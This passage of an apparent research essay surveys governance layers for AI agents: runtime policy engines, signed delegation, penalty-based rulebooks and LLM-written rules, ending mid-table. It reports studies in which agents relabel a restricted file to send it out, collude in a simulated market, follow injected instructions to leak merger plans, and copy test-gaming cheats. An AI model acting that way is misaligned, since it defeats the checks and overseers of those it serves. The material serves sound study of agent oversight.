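A runtime policy engine checks each action just before it happens. Amazon's cloud business announced one in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are in Cedar, Amazon's concise policy language. An example in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lets an agent refund customers. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

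```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.amount < 200 };
```

Suppose a customer wants $180 back for a broken lamp. The agent's model reads the complaint and writes a call to the tool *process_refund* with the amount 180. The call goes to a gateway between the agent and the tool, where a policy engine checks the role and the amount. The role is right and the amount is under the limit, so the gateway forwards the call and the customer gets the money. If the amount were $250, no rule would permit the call, so AWS would block it by default. The policy engine doesn't receive the complaint, so persuasive wording can't change its decision.

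This rule would still let the agent pay out $250 as two refunds of $125. *ToolGuardian* (2026) deals with dangerous combinations of calls by taking earlier calls into account. For instance, it can block a network connection because the agent has just read sensitive local files. *ActGov* (2026) also considers context, such as where the values in a call came from. It uses a language model to sort these details into categories, but fixed rules make the decision.

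AWS expects a company's security, compliance and operations teams to write the rules, which they can do without changing the agent's code. They can write them in ordinary English, which the software converts into Cedar. Before the agent starts each task, *Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a new policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. When the policy blocks a call, the software notifies the agent instead of the user, so the agent can try something else. All this depends on models writing the rules accurately.

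Other designs leave room for human judgement. *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or ask a person to decide. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) pauses an agent before it uses a sensitive tool, such as one that changes a database, until somebody approves. In the invented fish auction, a pause like this would have saved the honest buyer whose bank was slow.

Microsoft (2026) offers a standalone engine that accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML and usually checks an action in less than a tenth of a millisecond. It has since added the Agent Control Specification, a portable file that defines where, when and how an agent's software consults its policies. According to Microsoft, the file works with any agent framework or policy engine. The specification is an attempt at a standard, but a company could benefit from it even if no others adopted it, because the company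 could change suppliers without rebuilding its controls.

The gateway works much like the governor in an electronic institution, which an auction house attached to strangers' agents. But a company attaches a gateway to its own agent, mainly to protect itself, and can remove it at any time. Policy engines for agents are therefore closer to OPA and XACML than to electronic institutions.

### A file that crosses between companies

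A gateway needs better information when an action involves another company. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested a case in which an agent at one organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file. A specialist agent at Alpha can do the necessary work, but one at another organisation, Beta, would do it better. The agent holding the file normally needs approval to send it to Beta.

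An identity and delegation scheme would let Beta check that approval. The experiment didn't include one, but Alpha might issue a record like this invented one:

```
agent:        planner-7 (public key attached)
acts for:     Alpha
may:          send contract-12 to Beta's review agent
approved by:  Alpha's legal department
expires:      5 December 2026, 17:00
signed:       with Alpha's private key
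```

Planner-7 attaches the record to the file and signs its message with its own key. Beta's software checks both signatures, confirms that the file, the recipient and the time match the record, and queries Alpha's server to see whether Alpha has withdrawn the approval. If any check fails, Beta refuses the file. Otherwise it accepts the file and keeps the record, which it can show if Alpha later complains.

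Several proposals supply parts of such a scheme. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner can prove that they control it with a cryptographic key. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention a draft at the IETF, which sets many internet standards, for narrow permissions that expire quickly. In CoordX, a protocol they helped design, every action is a signed entry that identifies the permission authorising it. Within a single company, AWS rules can check permissions granted through OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account.

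Proof of identity is not enough if the permission can change on the way. In Abdullah X's experiment, each file had a visible label saying whether it could leave Alpha. In some scenarios, an ordinary step such as relabelling changed this to "allowed", although the original restriction still applied. A guard that checked only the current label let through violations in 22 of 96 such episodes. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the rules blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral's model for the other four, while the Google and OpenAI models committed none. A guard that checked the original restriction and any genuine approval let through no violations.

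Signatures don't make agents honest either. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a knowledge base where agents declare how they will use data, and the system withholds items whose contributors have ruled out that use. In a test with 50 invented agents, 78 of 158 notifications were forbidden, and the system blocked all 78. But it works only if agents declare their purposes truthfully. P3P had the same weakness. A signature on a false declaration at least shows who made it. Developers are discussing whether to add such declarations to A2A's agent cards.

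Verifiable identity is an advance over FIPA, which lacked it. A signed delegation also provides a message that grants permission, which Munindar Singh found missing from FIPA in 1998. Alpha can use these records on its own to trace which of its agents did what, but the records protect Alpha in dealings with Beta only once Beta agrees to check them.

### A public rulebook with penalties

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose something much closer to an electronic institution and cite ISLANDER and AMELI as forerunners. Their governance graph contains the standings an agent can have, such as *active*, *warned*, *fined* or *suspended*, and the permitted moves between them. A public file, the manifest, sets out the graph, the rules and the penalties. One program, the Oracle, searches public records for violations. Another, the Controller, changes agents' standings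 and applies the penalties.

The rules follow a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. This one comes, lightly edited, from a companion paper with the same main title by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), who tried out the idea in a simulated market:

```
who:      any firm in the market
must:     choose its quantities independently
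trigger:  the Oracle finds evidence of collusion
or else:  Active → Warning
```

Suppose a firm that could make similar amounts of two products makes 80 units of one and five of the other, leaving most of the second market to its rival. The Oracle calculates that the firm is unusually specialised and opens a case. The Controller checks that the manifest allows a move from *active* to *warned* and that no waiting period prevents it. It then records the evidence and the firm's new standing in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. In the next round, both firms' agents read that the firm is under review. The Controller fines the firm if it continues, but the firm can return to good standing if it diversifies for long enough.

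Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so if an auction house changes its payment deadline, an auditor can tell which version of the rules was in force when each entry was made.

The graph is also far smaller than the specification of an electronic institution, because it describes only an agent's standing and not every step of a conversation. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that a graph with two standings needs about three parameters and one with three standings about nine, but these estimates leave out most of the work of defining a violation. In the simulated market, the Oracle checked for four signs of collusion, including sudden changes in the same direction and high concentration, and the designers had to choose thresholds for them. The graph could be reused in another market, but somebody would have to write a new detector.

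### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The market had two firms and two products. Each firm was run by an LLM agent told to maximise the firm's long-run profit. Each agent saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes, but it could not message its rival.

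The firms had good reason to divide the market. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one set out to replicate, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total output. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Those numbers give the following results per round:

| | Output of its cheaper product | Output of its dearer product | Price | Profit per firm |
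|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Each leaves one product to the other | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |

Each firm gains about $356 a round by keeping out of the other's market, and customers pay more.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, a governance graph was in force, and the agents received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it.

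The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three of the six set-ups and different models in the other three. Each set-up ran 15 times in each condition, for 90 runs per condition and 270 in all.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two quantities to measure collusion. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, so it equals 1 if one firm makes everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the average. They compared both with their values under competition, which are about 0.54 and 0.27 for the numbers above, and placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run was severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level.

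| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph | Effect of the graph against no rules | Effect of the graph against the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Specialisation above competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% | 1.51 | 1.50 |

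The last two columns give Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six set-ups. The written prohibition had mixed effects. With Grok-4 Fast in both firms, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

### Why the prohibition failed and the penalties worked

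The prohibition competed with an instruction to maximise profit and carried no penalty, only a warning that decisions "may be monitored". Under the governance graph, fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%. On a profit of $1,800, the lowest fine is $630. Dividing the market earns an extra $356, so it stops being profitable once the chance of the lowest fine exceeds about 56%, or about 20% for the highest fine. A retailer might make the same calculation about Global Privacy Control, but here the penalties were frequent. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The threat alone was evidently not enough, and many agents had to be penalised.

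But the fines may not fully explain the result. The notices also included advice to diversify across products, and no condition tested this advice without the fines. The Oracle also penalised concentration and specialisation, the same quantities that the researchers used to measure success. A firm could meet its requirements by making enough of both products, whether or not it competed hard on price. To regain good standing, firms had to reduce concentration to 0.65, which is still about 21% above the competitive level in the example and would count as moderate collusion. The researchers used pilot runs to help choose the penalties, but fixed them before the main experiment.

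Written rules can work much better than this. Abdullah X compared several ways of protecting Alpha's files, with 384 episodes for each:

| Rule | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction and approvals | 0 |

Agents given the detailed written rule never tried to break it. With the better guard, they tried in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these they then finished the job legitimately. A ban on sending a particular file is easier to follow than a ban on dividing a market, because whether a market is divided depends partly on what the rival does. Agents also gave up little by obeying the file rule, since sending the file without approval earned 10 points and getting approval first earned 9. The written prohibition in the Cournot market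 was therefore a hard test for written rules. Its result is limited evidence about written rules in general, and weaker still about rules trained into a model, which the experiment did not examine.

Penalties don't always deter LLM agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a town of ten Grok agents, one of which, Anchor, had a profile telling it to "manufacture productive conflict". In one of their studies, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. When the software blocked crimes, none occurred. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion between LLM agents can outlast the incentive that produced it, because the agents' memory preserves it.

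*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the governance graph to a market of 18 LLM traders and gradually added cheaters. Honest traders scored 1,288 in total with the graph, 1,209 without any mechanism, and 1,556 when they could use a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade. Each figure comes from a single run, so the graph's small advantage could be chance. The results still fit those from the town, where preventing bad behaviour also worked better than punishing it.

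A simulated market also leaves out most of what makes regulation difficult. In the Cournot experiment, the Oracle saw each firm's output, and the firms could not return under a new name or bribe the regulator. There were no new competitors or contracts. The researchers ran the firms and the regulator themselves, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to join. In a real market, the firms that gained most from collusion would have the strongest reason not to join.

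### When structure helps more than a stronger model

Some rules may become unnecessary as models improve. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares the benefits of better rules with those of a better model. Its "institutions" are mostly procedures for sharing and checking information rather than prohibitions, but they include audits and sanctions.

In one test, a group of agents had to find the right answer among 12 candidates, using clues on 16 cards. Each agent saw only some of the cards. Under the institution, software checked every agent's report against the card it had seen and put the valid reports into a shared table, which a final agent used to choose an answer. The test compared a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that used this procedure with a 70-billion-parameter one that did not, and both made the same number of model calls. Over 50 puzzles, the smaller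 model scored 58 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 44 to 72.

The procedure helped because it brought the clues together. Accuracy was 26% when agents covered only 36% of the decisive clues and 100% when they covered all of them. A stronger model can't deduce a clue that nobody shares. In another test, where several agents repeated the same misleading evidence, checking reports against the original records put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one.

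Han tested sanctions on simple simulated agents, some of which lied for private gain. Auditing 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. But if the audits couldn't establish whether a report was false, none of the four levels of sanction improved accuracy. Any penalty for insincerity under FIPA would have had this problem. Han couldn't confirm the result with language models, because they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

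Stronger models sometimes made the procedures redundant. Across three other tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 benefited a lot from having a valid procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit because it could work out the same information itself. The latest models would probably need even less help of this kind. However, better reasoning doesn't give an agent information that others withhold or make a buyer and a seller want the same thing.

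Rules outside the model can also keep working when the model changes. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement whose software checked every action against the state of the world. They replaced its hand-written agents with a language model, and none of its 2,581 claims to have finished a job was false. When they fed false information to the hand-written agents, those that trusted it wasted about 900 actions per run, but the software rejected every invalid attempt. The experiment didn't include a capable agent trying to get around the rules.

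### What each layer requires

| | Rules trained into the model | Policy engine | Identity and delegation | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must specify | Principles and training examples | Tools, roles, limits and exceptions | Who may grant which powers, for how long, and how to cancel them | Standings, penalties, ways to recover, and how to detect violations |
| Who specifies it | The model's developer | The company that runs the agent | The agent's owner, in a format the other side accepts | Whoever runs the market |
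| How it applies rules | Influences what the agent tries to do | Regimentation | Regimentation, plus evidence for later disputes | Mainly enforcement, with suspension as a last resort |
| Benefit to a single adopter | Yes | Yes | Some, for internal records | Little, unless one company owns all the agents or controls access to the market |
| Closest older framework | None | XACML and OPA, with some resemblance to governors | FIPA's names and messages, with proof added | Electronic institutions and 2OPL's sanctions |

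The governance graph has much in common with the Barcelona group's work. It has a public specification and software that applies it, and it doesn't require inspecting the agents' code. But participants can now learn the rules from a notice in ordinary English, so their owners don't have to program them for each institution. An LLM agent that read about a new *pending* state in the fish auction could probably adapt to it, though the auction house would still have to think of adding it.

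### Rules for the whole internet

The most ambitious proposals cover agents that have no common owner or marketplace. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. It divides each of these requirements into the same four parts, which gives 16 kinds of institution, including counterparts of courts, legislatures and schools. Ruan used this scheme to assess OpenClaw, an open-source agent system whose users' agents can meet on Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents. By Ruan's count, OpenClaw's institutions performed at most 19% of 64 necessary functions.

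Ruan recommends building the missing institutions early, before agents' habits become hard to change, but describes the scheme as a design specification and doesn't predict that agents will comply. That leaves open why anyone would join. OpenClaw's agents run on machines owned by many different people, and no central operator can make them all accept a court's decisions. Suspending an agent has little effect if others still trade with it. The scheme therefore needs either nearly universal adoption or control over something every agent needs, such as payments or access to a popular marketplace.

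Researchers at Google DeepMind make similar assumptions in their work on "distributional AGI safety", which inspired Pierucci and colleagues. They propose permanent cryptographic identities, tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and contracts that software can check. A permanent identity helps exclude offenders only if other agents refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one.

CoordX doesn't need universal adoption because it involves only the parties that share a record. Each keeps a copy and checks every entry against the same rules, so they don't have to trust a central operator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this with agents from three simulated organisations, one of which could act as host. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against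 others. With a shared record, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The agents could not attack the protocol itself, so this was not a full test of its security.

A group as small as Acklin's three insurers could adopt such a shared record if its members agreed on the rules and installed the software. Strangers on the open internet would have to do the same before their first transaction, and each could usually find someone willing to trade without the record.

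## Do language models make rules cheaper to write and less brittle?

Several of these governance layers rely on a language model to write rules or to judge whether an agent has broken one. If models do this well, they remove much of what made electronic institutions laborious and brittle. On the evidence so far, models have made rules much easier to draft but only somewhat easier to check. They can also handle cases that a formal specification cannot, but they fail in ways that formal rules do not.

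### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe a system that turns ordinary sentences into access rules. The rules follow a standard from NIST, the US standards institute. Take the sentence "Students cannot register for a course after registration closes", adapted from one of their examples. A language model first fills in a fixed form, simplified here:

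```
kind:       prohibition
who:        student
action:     register
on what:    course
condition:  after registration closes
strength:   must not
source:     sentence 12
```

The software limits the model's output to this form, so the model can't omit a required field or name a course as the person registering. Ordinary code converts the form into a formal rule, then turns the rule back into English. A separate call to the model compares the meaning of this English version with that of the original sentence. If they don't match, a person looks at both and corrects the form if necessary. Once the person has dealt with every flagged rule, the policy goes to the engine that enforces it.

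Habib and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, on 714 sentences from requirements documents for a health-record, a course-registration and a conference system. All 714 forms produced usable rules, compared with 95.5% when the software did not constrain the output. The team judged 95.7% of the translations faithful to their sentences. They marked the translations themselves, with a language model's help, but did not know which system had produced each one.

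The other 31 translations were wrong. In 18 of them, the model recorded that one thing contained another, such as a list within a system, but left out a permission or duty. Seven had the wrong trigger, four had lost a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence. The automatic check sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 errors. To find the other five, somebody would have had to read the remaining 639 sentences. Translating everything took about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, and checking the translations took about three more minutes.

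The engine can enforce even a correctly translated rule incorrectly. NIST's own engine can't evaluate conditions, so the software exports them as comments and applies every prohibition at all times. The rule above would therefore stop students from registering even before the deadline. Without their conditions, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) would have given more access than the policy allowed. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the export and letting the application check them, which requires more code.

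The price of translation is falling quickly. The same team's previous system, *Text2NGAC* (2026), combined several commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, because no single model did as well. It cost between $11 and $47 per 1,000 sentences and was meant to support expert review, not to run unsupervised. The newer system had no such fees and translated more of the same sentences faithfully (95.7% against 90.2%). Other teams have had similar success with different material. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from AI policy frameworks and company standards, and report that these closely matched the rules people produced.

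Models can also translate parts of a policy that people have not coded by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) starts from an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records, 23 rules of which another team had already coded by hand. Mondl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the policy into Cedar, Cedar's tools to look for contradictions, and a second model to judge whether the rules matched the policy. They then applied the rules to recorded agent runs. In one set of recordings, the agents had broken none of the 23 handwritten rules, but the generated rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

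The experiment doesn't show how much useful work the rules would have prevented, because it tested them on recordings. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient and get confirmation before changing anything, and an agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. Mondl and colleagues warn that when generated rules are too narrow, developers may switch off the protection entirely.

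### A valid rule with the wrong meaning

Suppose the auction house in the invented fish auction has the policy "Buyers may view their own invoices", and a model translates it into Cedar like this:

```
permit (principal in Role::"buyer", action == Action::"view",
        resource in Folder::"invoices");
```

The rule is grammatically valid, every name in it exists, and it contradicts no other rule. But it lets every buyer see every invoice, including what competitors paid. The correct version needs a condition before the semicolon:

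```
when { resource.buyer == principal }
```

| Test request | Correct decision | Decision under the model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer opens its own invoice | Allow | Allow |
| A visitor opens an invoice | Deny | Deny |
| A buyer opens a competitor's invoice | Deny | Allow |

A tester who didn't think of the competitor would approve the rule. The buyers might not complain either, since each can see everything it needs. A rule that is too generous can go unnoticed for years, whereas people soon report one that is too strict.

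Habib and colleagues discuss the same kind of mistake, in which a user who should see only a patient's identifier gets the whole record. The structural checks in *Text2NGAC* caught only 9.2% of 120 deliberately inserted errors of this kind. Translating the rules back into English and comparing them with the source caught 90.8%. In the auction, this method would probably reveal that the words "their own" were missing.

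*FormalRx* (2026) points out that it can also fail, because an error in the original translation can disappear in the translation back to English. If the faulty rule came back as "Buyers can view their invoices", a reviewer might well approve it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a step in which a model translates the English into logic again and software tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed.

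An experiment by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, produced a rule that was too strict. They had a model translate an airline's customer-service policy into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, five times. They revised each version until it agreed with a model's judgement of every decision in ten practice tasks, except where the model had judged wrongly. Then they tested the versions on three new tasks, running each task five times per version. Two versions succeeded in all 15 trials, as did a handwritten policy, but the worst succeeded in only ten.

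Seven of the eight failures across the five versions came from one cancellation task. Under the airline's policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only when the right to cancel depends on travel insurance. The faulty translation required an acceptable reason for every cancellation. The practice tasks included three attempts to cancel, all improper, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

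### Which costs remain

Language models have left people little work in drafting rules and getting the syntax right, and they have probably made updates much less work too. In the invented auction, a model could propose most of the twelve changes that the slow bank made necessary. AWS software generates Cedar rules from plain English and checks whether any are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. AWS also offers a mode that logs a policy's decisions without enforcing them, so a company can look for mistakes before they harm anyone.

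A language model cannot settle what a rule ought to be. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formal version, and *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. In the auction, "pay promptly" might mean within the hour to a fisherman and by the end of the day to a restaurant. A model can suggest a deadline, but the people affected still have to agree to it.

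People can often recognise that a language model has misread what they want, even if they couldn't have specified it correctly beforehand. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) is therefore too pessimistic in presenting a paradox. It argues that if administrators can specify exactly what they want, existing tools can compile it without a language model, and if they can't, nobody has a standard for judging the model's version.

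Reviewers do have to be able to see what a policy allows, however. Vatsa and colleagues asked people to review changes to access policies. On the hardest question, people who read the raw code were right 39% of the time, while those given a readable summary were right 93% of the time. The summaries came from a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy allows and has a model simplify the description. The tool rejects any simplification that differs too much from the exact result. Better summaries could reduce the work of approving policies, although a person still has to read them.

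Rules written by people need checking too. Of the 714 reference answers that Habib and colleagues used, 18 were too general. One gave patients access to all their appointments when the source covered only upcoming ones.

Rules about the order of events are also harder to check. Many of an electronic institution's norms are of this kind, such as paying before collecting, whereas Cedar evaluates each request separately. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, accepts existing Cedar rules and adds conditions about earlier events. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on these conditions, and a policy that looks right for one call at a time can fail when an agent makes several at once.

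### What a model can do about the slow bank

The electronic institution rejected the honest buyer's payment because its rules made no allowance for a bank that was holding the money. Suppose the auction house had instead given a language model this instruction:

```
Buyers must pay by noon. If a delay is not the buyer's fault,
allow reasonable extra time and keep the box cold.
```

The bank writes that a fraud check will hold the transfer until three. The model confirms that the transfer covers the price and gives the buyer until four. Nobody has to add a role, a state or a condition for this case. *Contemporary Agent Technology* identifies the slow manual work of adding knowledge to older rule-based systems as the main limit on their usefulness. Training already gives a language model a rough idea of what a fraud check is and why the delay isn't the buyer's fault.

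Language models can also make strict rules less disruptive for the agents that must follow them. In the simulated mining settlement built by Marsden and colleagues, the original scripted agents could not learn from a refusal. In one contested situation they retried about 41 times, while agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash stood down.

Palumbo and colleagues found a similar benefit in customer service. They ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without a formal airline policy that blocked improper actions and returned feedback. Average success was 74.7% without the policy and 81.5% with it. In runs where the policy blocked at least one action, success was 31 percentage points higher than in runs of the same tasks without the policy, so the agents evidently often corrected themselves and carried on. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.2 improving from 63.0%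 to 77.5% and Gemini falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

A flexible agent can't do much about a rule that forbids the right action, as the faulty cancellation rule did. In another of the team's tests, the agent read documents and messages that might contain malicious instructions. One policy blocked any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted text, which cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. Under a finer policy, which traced where each value in an action had come from, it completed 62.5%. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might more often find a permitted way to finish after a refusal. But the agent was the same under both policies, so the difference in completion rates comes from the rules.

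### How well models recognise norms and violations

The benchmarks *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) and *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,232 tasks, directly tested how well models reason about obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Other experiments, including Vaid's (2026) in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested related skills incidentally.

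| Source | Date | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* | October 2025 | Basic inferences, such as from "must" to "may" | Several | Inconsistent answers even from the best |
| Vatsa and colleagues | October 2025 | Predict whether a cloud policy allows a request | Grok 3, the best tested | 67.9% correct |
| Dou and colleagues | April 2026 | Hard questions on tax and housing rules | Several leading models | Best scores of 44.4% on tax and 46.6 out of 100 on housing |
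| Habib and colleagues | November 2026 | Find errors inserted into formal rules | Qwen3.8-27B | Found 94.6%, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of supposedly correct rules |
| Vaid | November 2026 | Review code for forbidden tricks | GPT-5.6 Luna | Approved 1 cheat out of 172 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. Companies have released stronger models since the older tests, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The November results suggest that models can usually recognise a violation when the rule is clear.

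### Different readings and hidden instructions

A model might apply a vague rule inconsistently, deciding that "reasonable extra time" means one hour for one buyer and four for the next. A formal rule gives the same answer every time, and a buyer who lost a box could find out which condition had failed. A model might give the buyer a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what caused the decision.

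A dishonest buyer could also forge the bank's message and add an instruction to mark the box as paid. Such attacks work because a model receives instructions and data together as text. Palumbo and colleagues tried one on an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. One document contained instructions, disguised as part of a compliance audit, to send secret merger plans to an outsider. Although the agent's prompt prohibited leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

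The agent ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, and current models may resist attacks better. No attack succeeded when formal policies controlled the agent's tools, but this protection depends on every email passing through the control.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also break a rule it appears to understand. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

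When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. Software marked the code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A later experiment traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

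Catching the cheat gave limited protection. When a model reviewed the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record still contained code that worked. In another experiment, the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, which reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team's chat cut cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. After the software had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

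Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents kept quiet, the overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

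The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The design made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest program could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so cheating could be much rarer in ordinary work.

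Even so, the results weigh against relying on agents to uphold norms among themselves. Such a norm survives only if most agents keep following it after one has broken it. Here, a single visible violation often led most of the others to break the norm too, especially if the software had approved the violation. Agents that share a model may also start breaking norms together, so mixing models might help, although Vaid did not test this. Vaid recommends that software accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

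Ordinary code could have stopped some of the cheating, for example by blocking edits to the test file. The ban on special cases is harder to enforce with code. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that Vaid's detection program flagged were real cheats. A revised version of the program raised that figure above 99%, but Vaid still had language models read the code to confirm each case.

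### Formal rules, model judgement or both

| | Formal rules written by people | Model judgement alone | Model-written rules enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing and changing rules | High | Very low | Low for drafting, but people still have to approve the meaning |
| Cost of each decision | Almost nothing | At least one call to a model | Almost nothing, unless a model has to supply the facts |
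| Coverage | Cases the authors foresaw | Almost any case, including vague rules | Cases that the policy or the model foresaw |
| Checkability | Software can test the rules, and decisions are repeatable | People can review past decisions but can't prove much about future ones | As good as for handwritten rules, once somebody has checked the translation |

Model judgement is the easiest to update, because a company only has to edit the policy text. *LPG* (2026) reports that safety models of this kind need no retraining when the rules change, but that the ones that reason step by step run more than ten times slower. The Datalog engine that Palumbo and colleagues used typically took under a millisecond per decision.

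Rules enforced by code can still depend on a model's judgement. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a model translate a policy into logical rules in advance. But to apply them, the system must decide from the conversation whether, for example, a request is educational or fictional. If it gets this wrong, sound rules will produce a wrong decision. Palumbo and colleagues' cancellation policy had a similar weakness, because its software did not recognise the way one customer phrased a reason. The handwritten policy missed the phrase too but allowed the cancellation because it accepted other grounds.

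A safer design lets models make the judgements where mistakes do little harm. In the knowledge base Johnson designed, a language model judges whether a new item is relevant to an agent, and fixed rules decide whether the agent may receive it. If the model misjudges relevance, the agent gets a useless notification or misses a useful one, but the rules still apply.

The fish auction could work the same way. Code would enforce two limits: no box leaves without cleared money or a guarantee, and no extension runs past five o'clock. Within those limits, a model would decide whether a buyer's excuse deserved more time. A forged notice or an odd reading of "reasonable" might tie up a box for an afternoon, but it couldn't release the fish to a buyer who had neither paid nor provided a guarantee.

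## Who has a reason to adopt a governance layer now?

Language models have made governance layers easier to write, so adoption now depends more on who gains from them. A company that deploys agents often has the clearest reason to adopt one, because it loses money when its agents make mistakes. Card networks, large platforms and governments are best placed to make others adopt a layer.

| Party | What it gains | What it pays | What it can compel |
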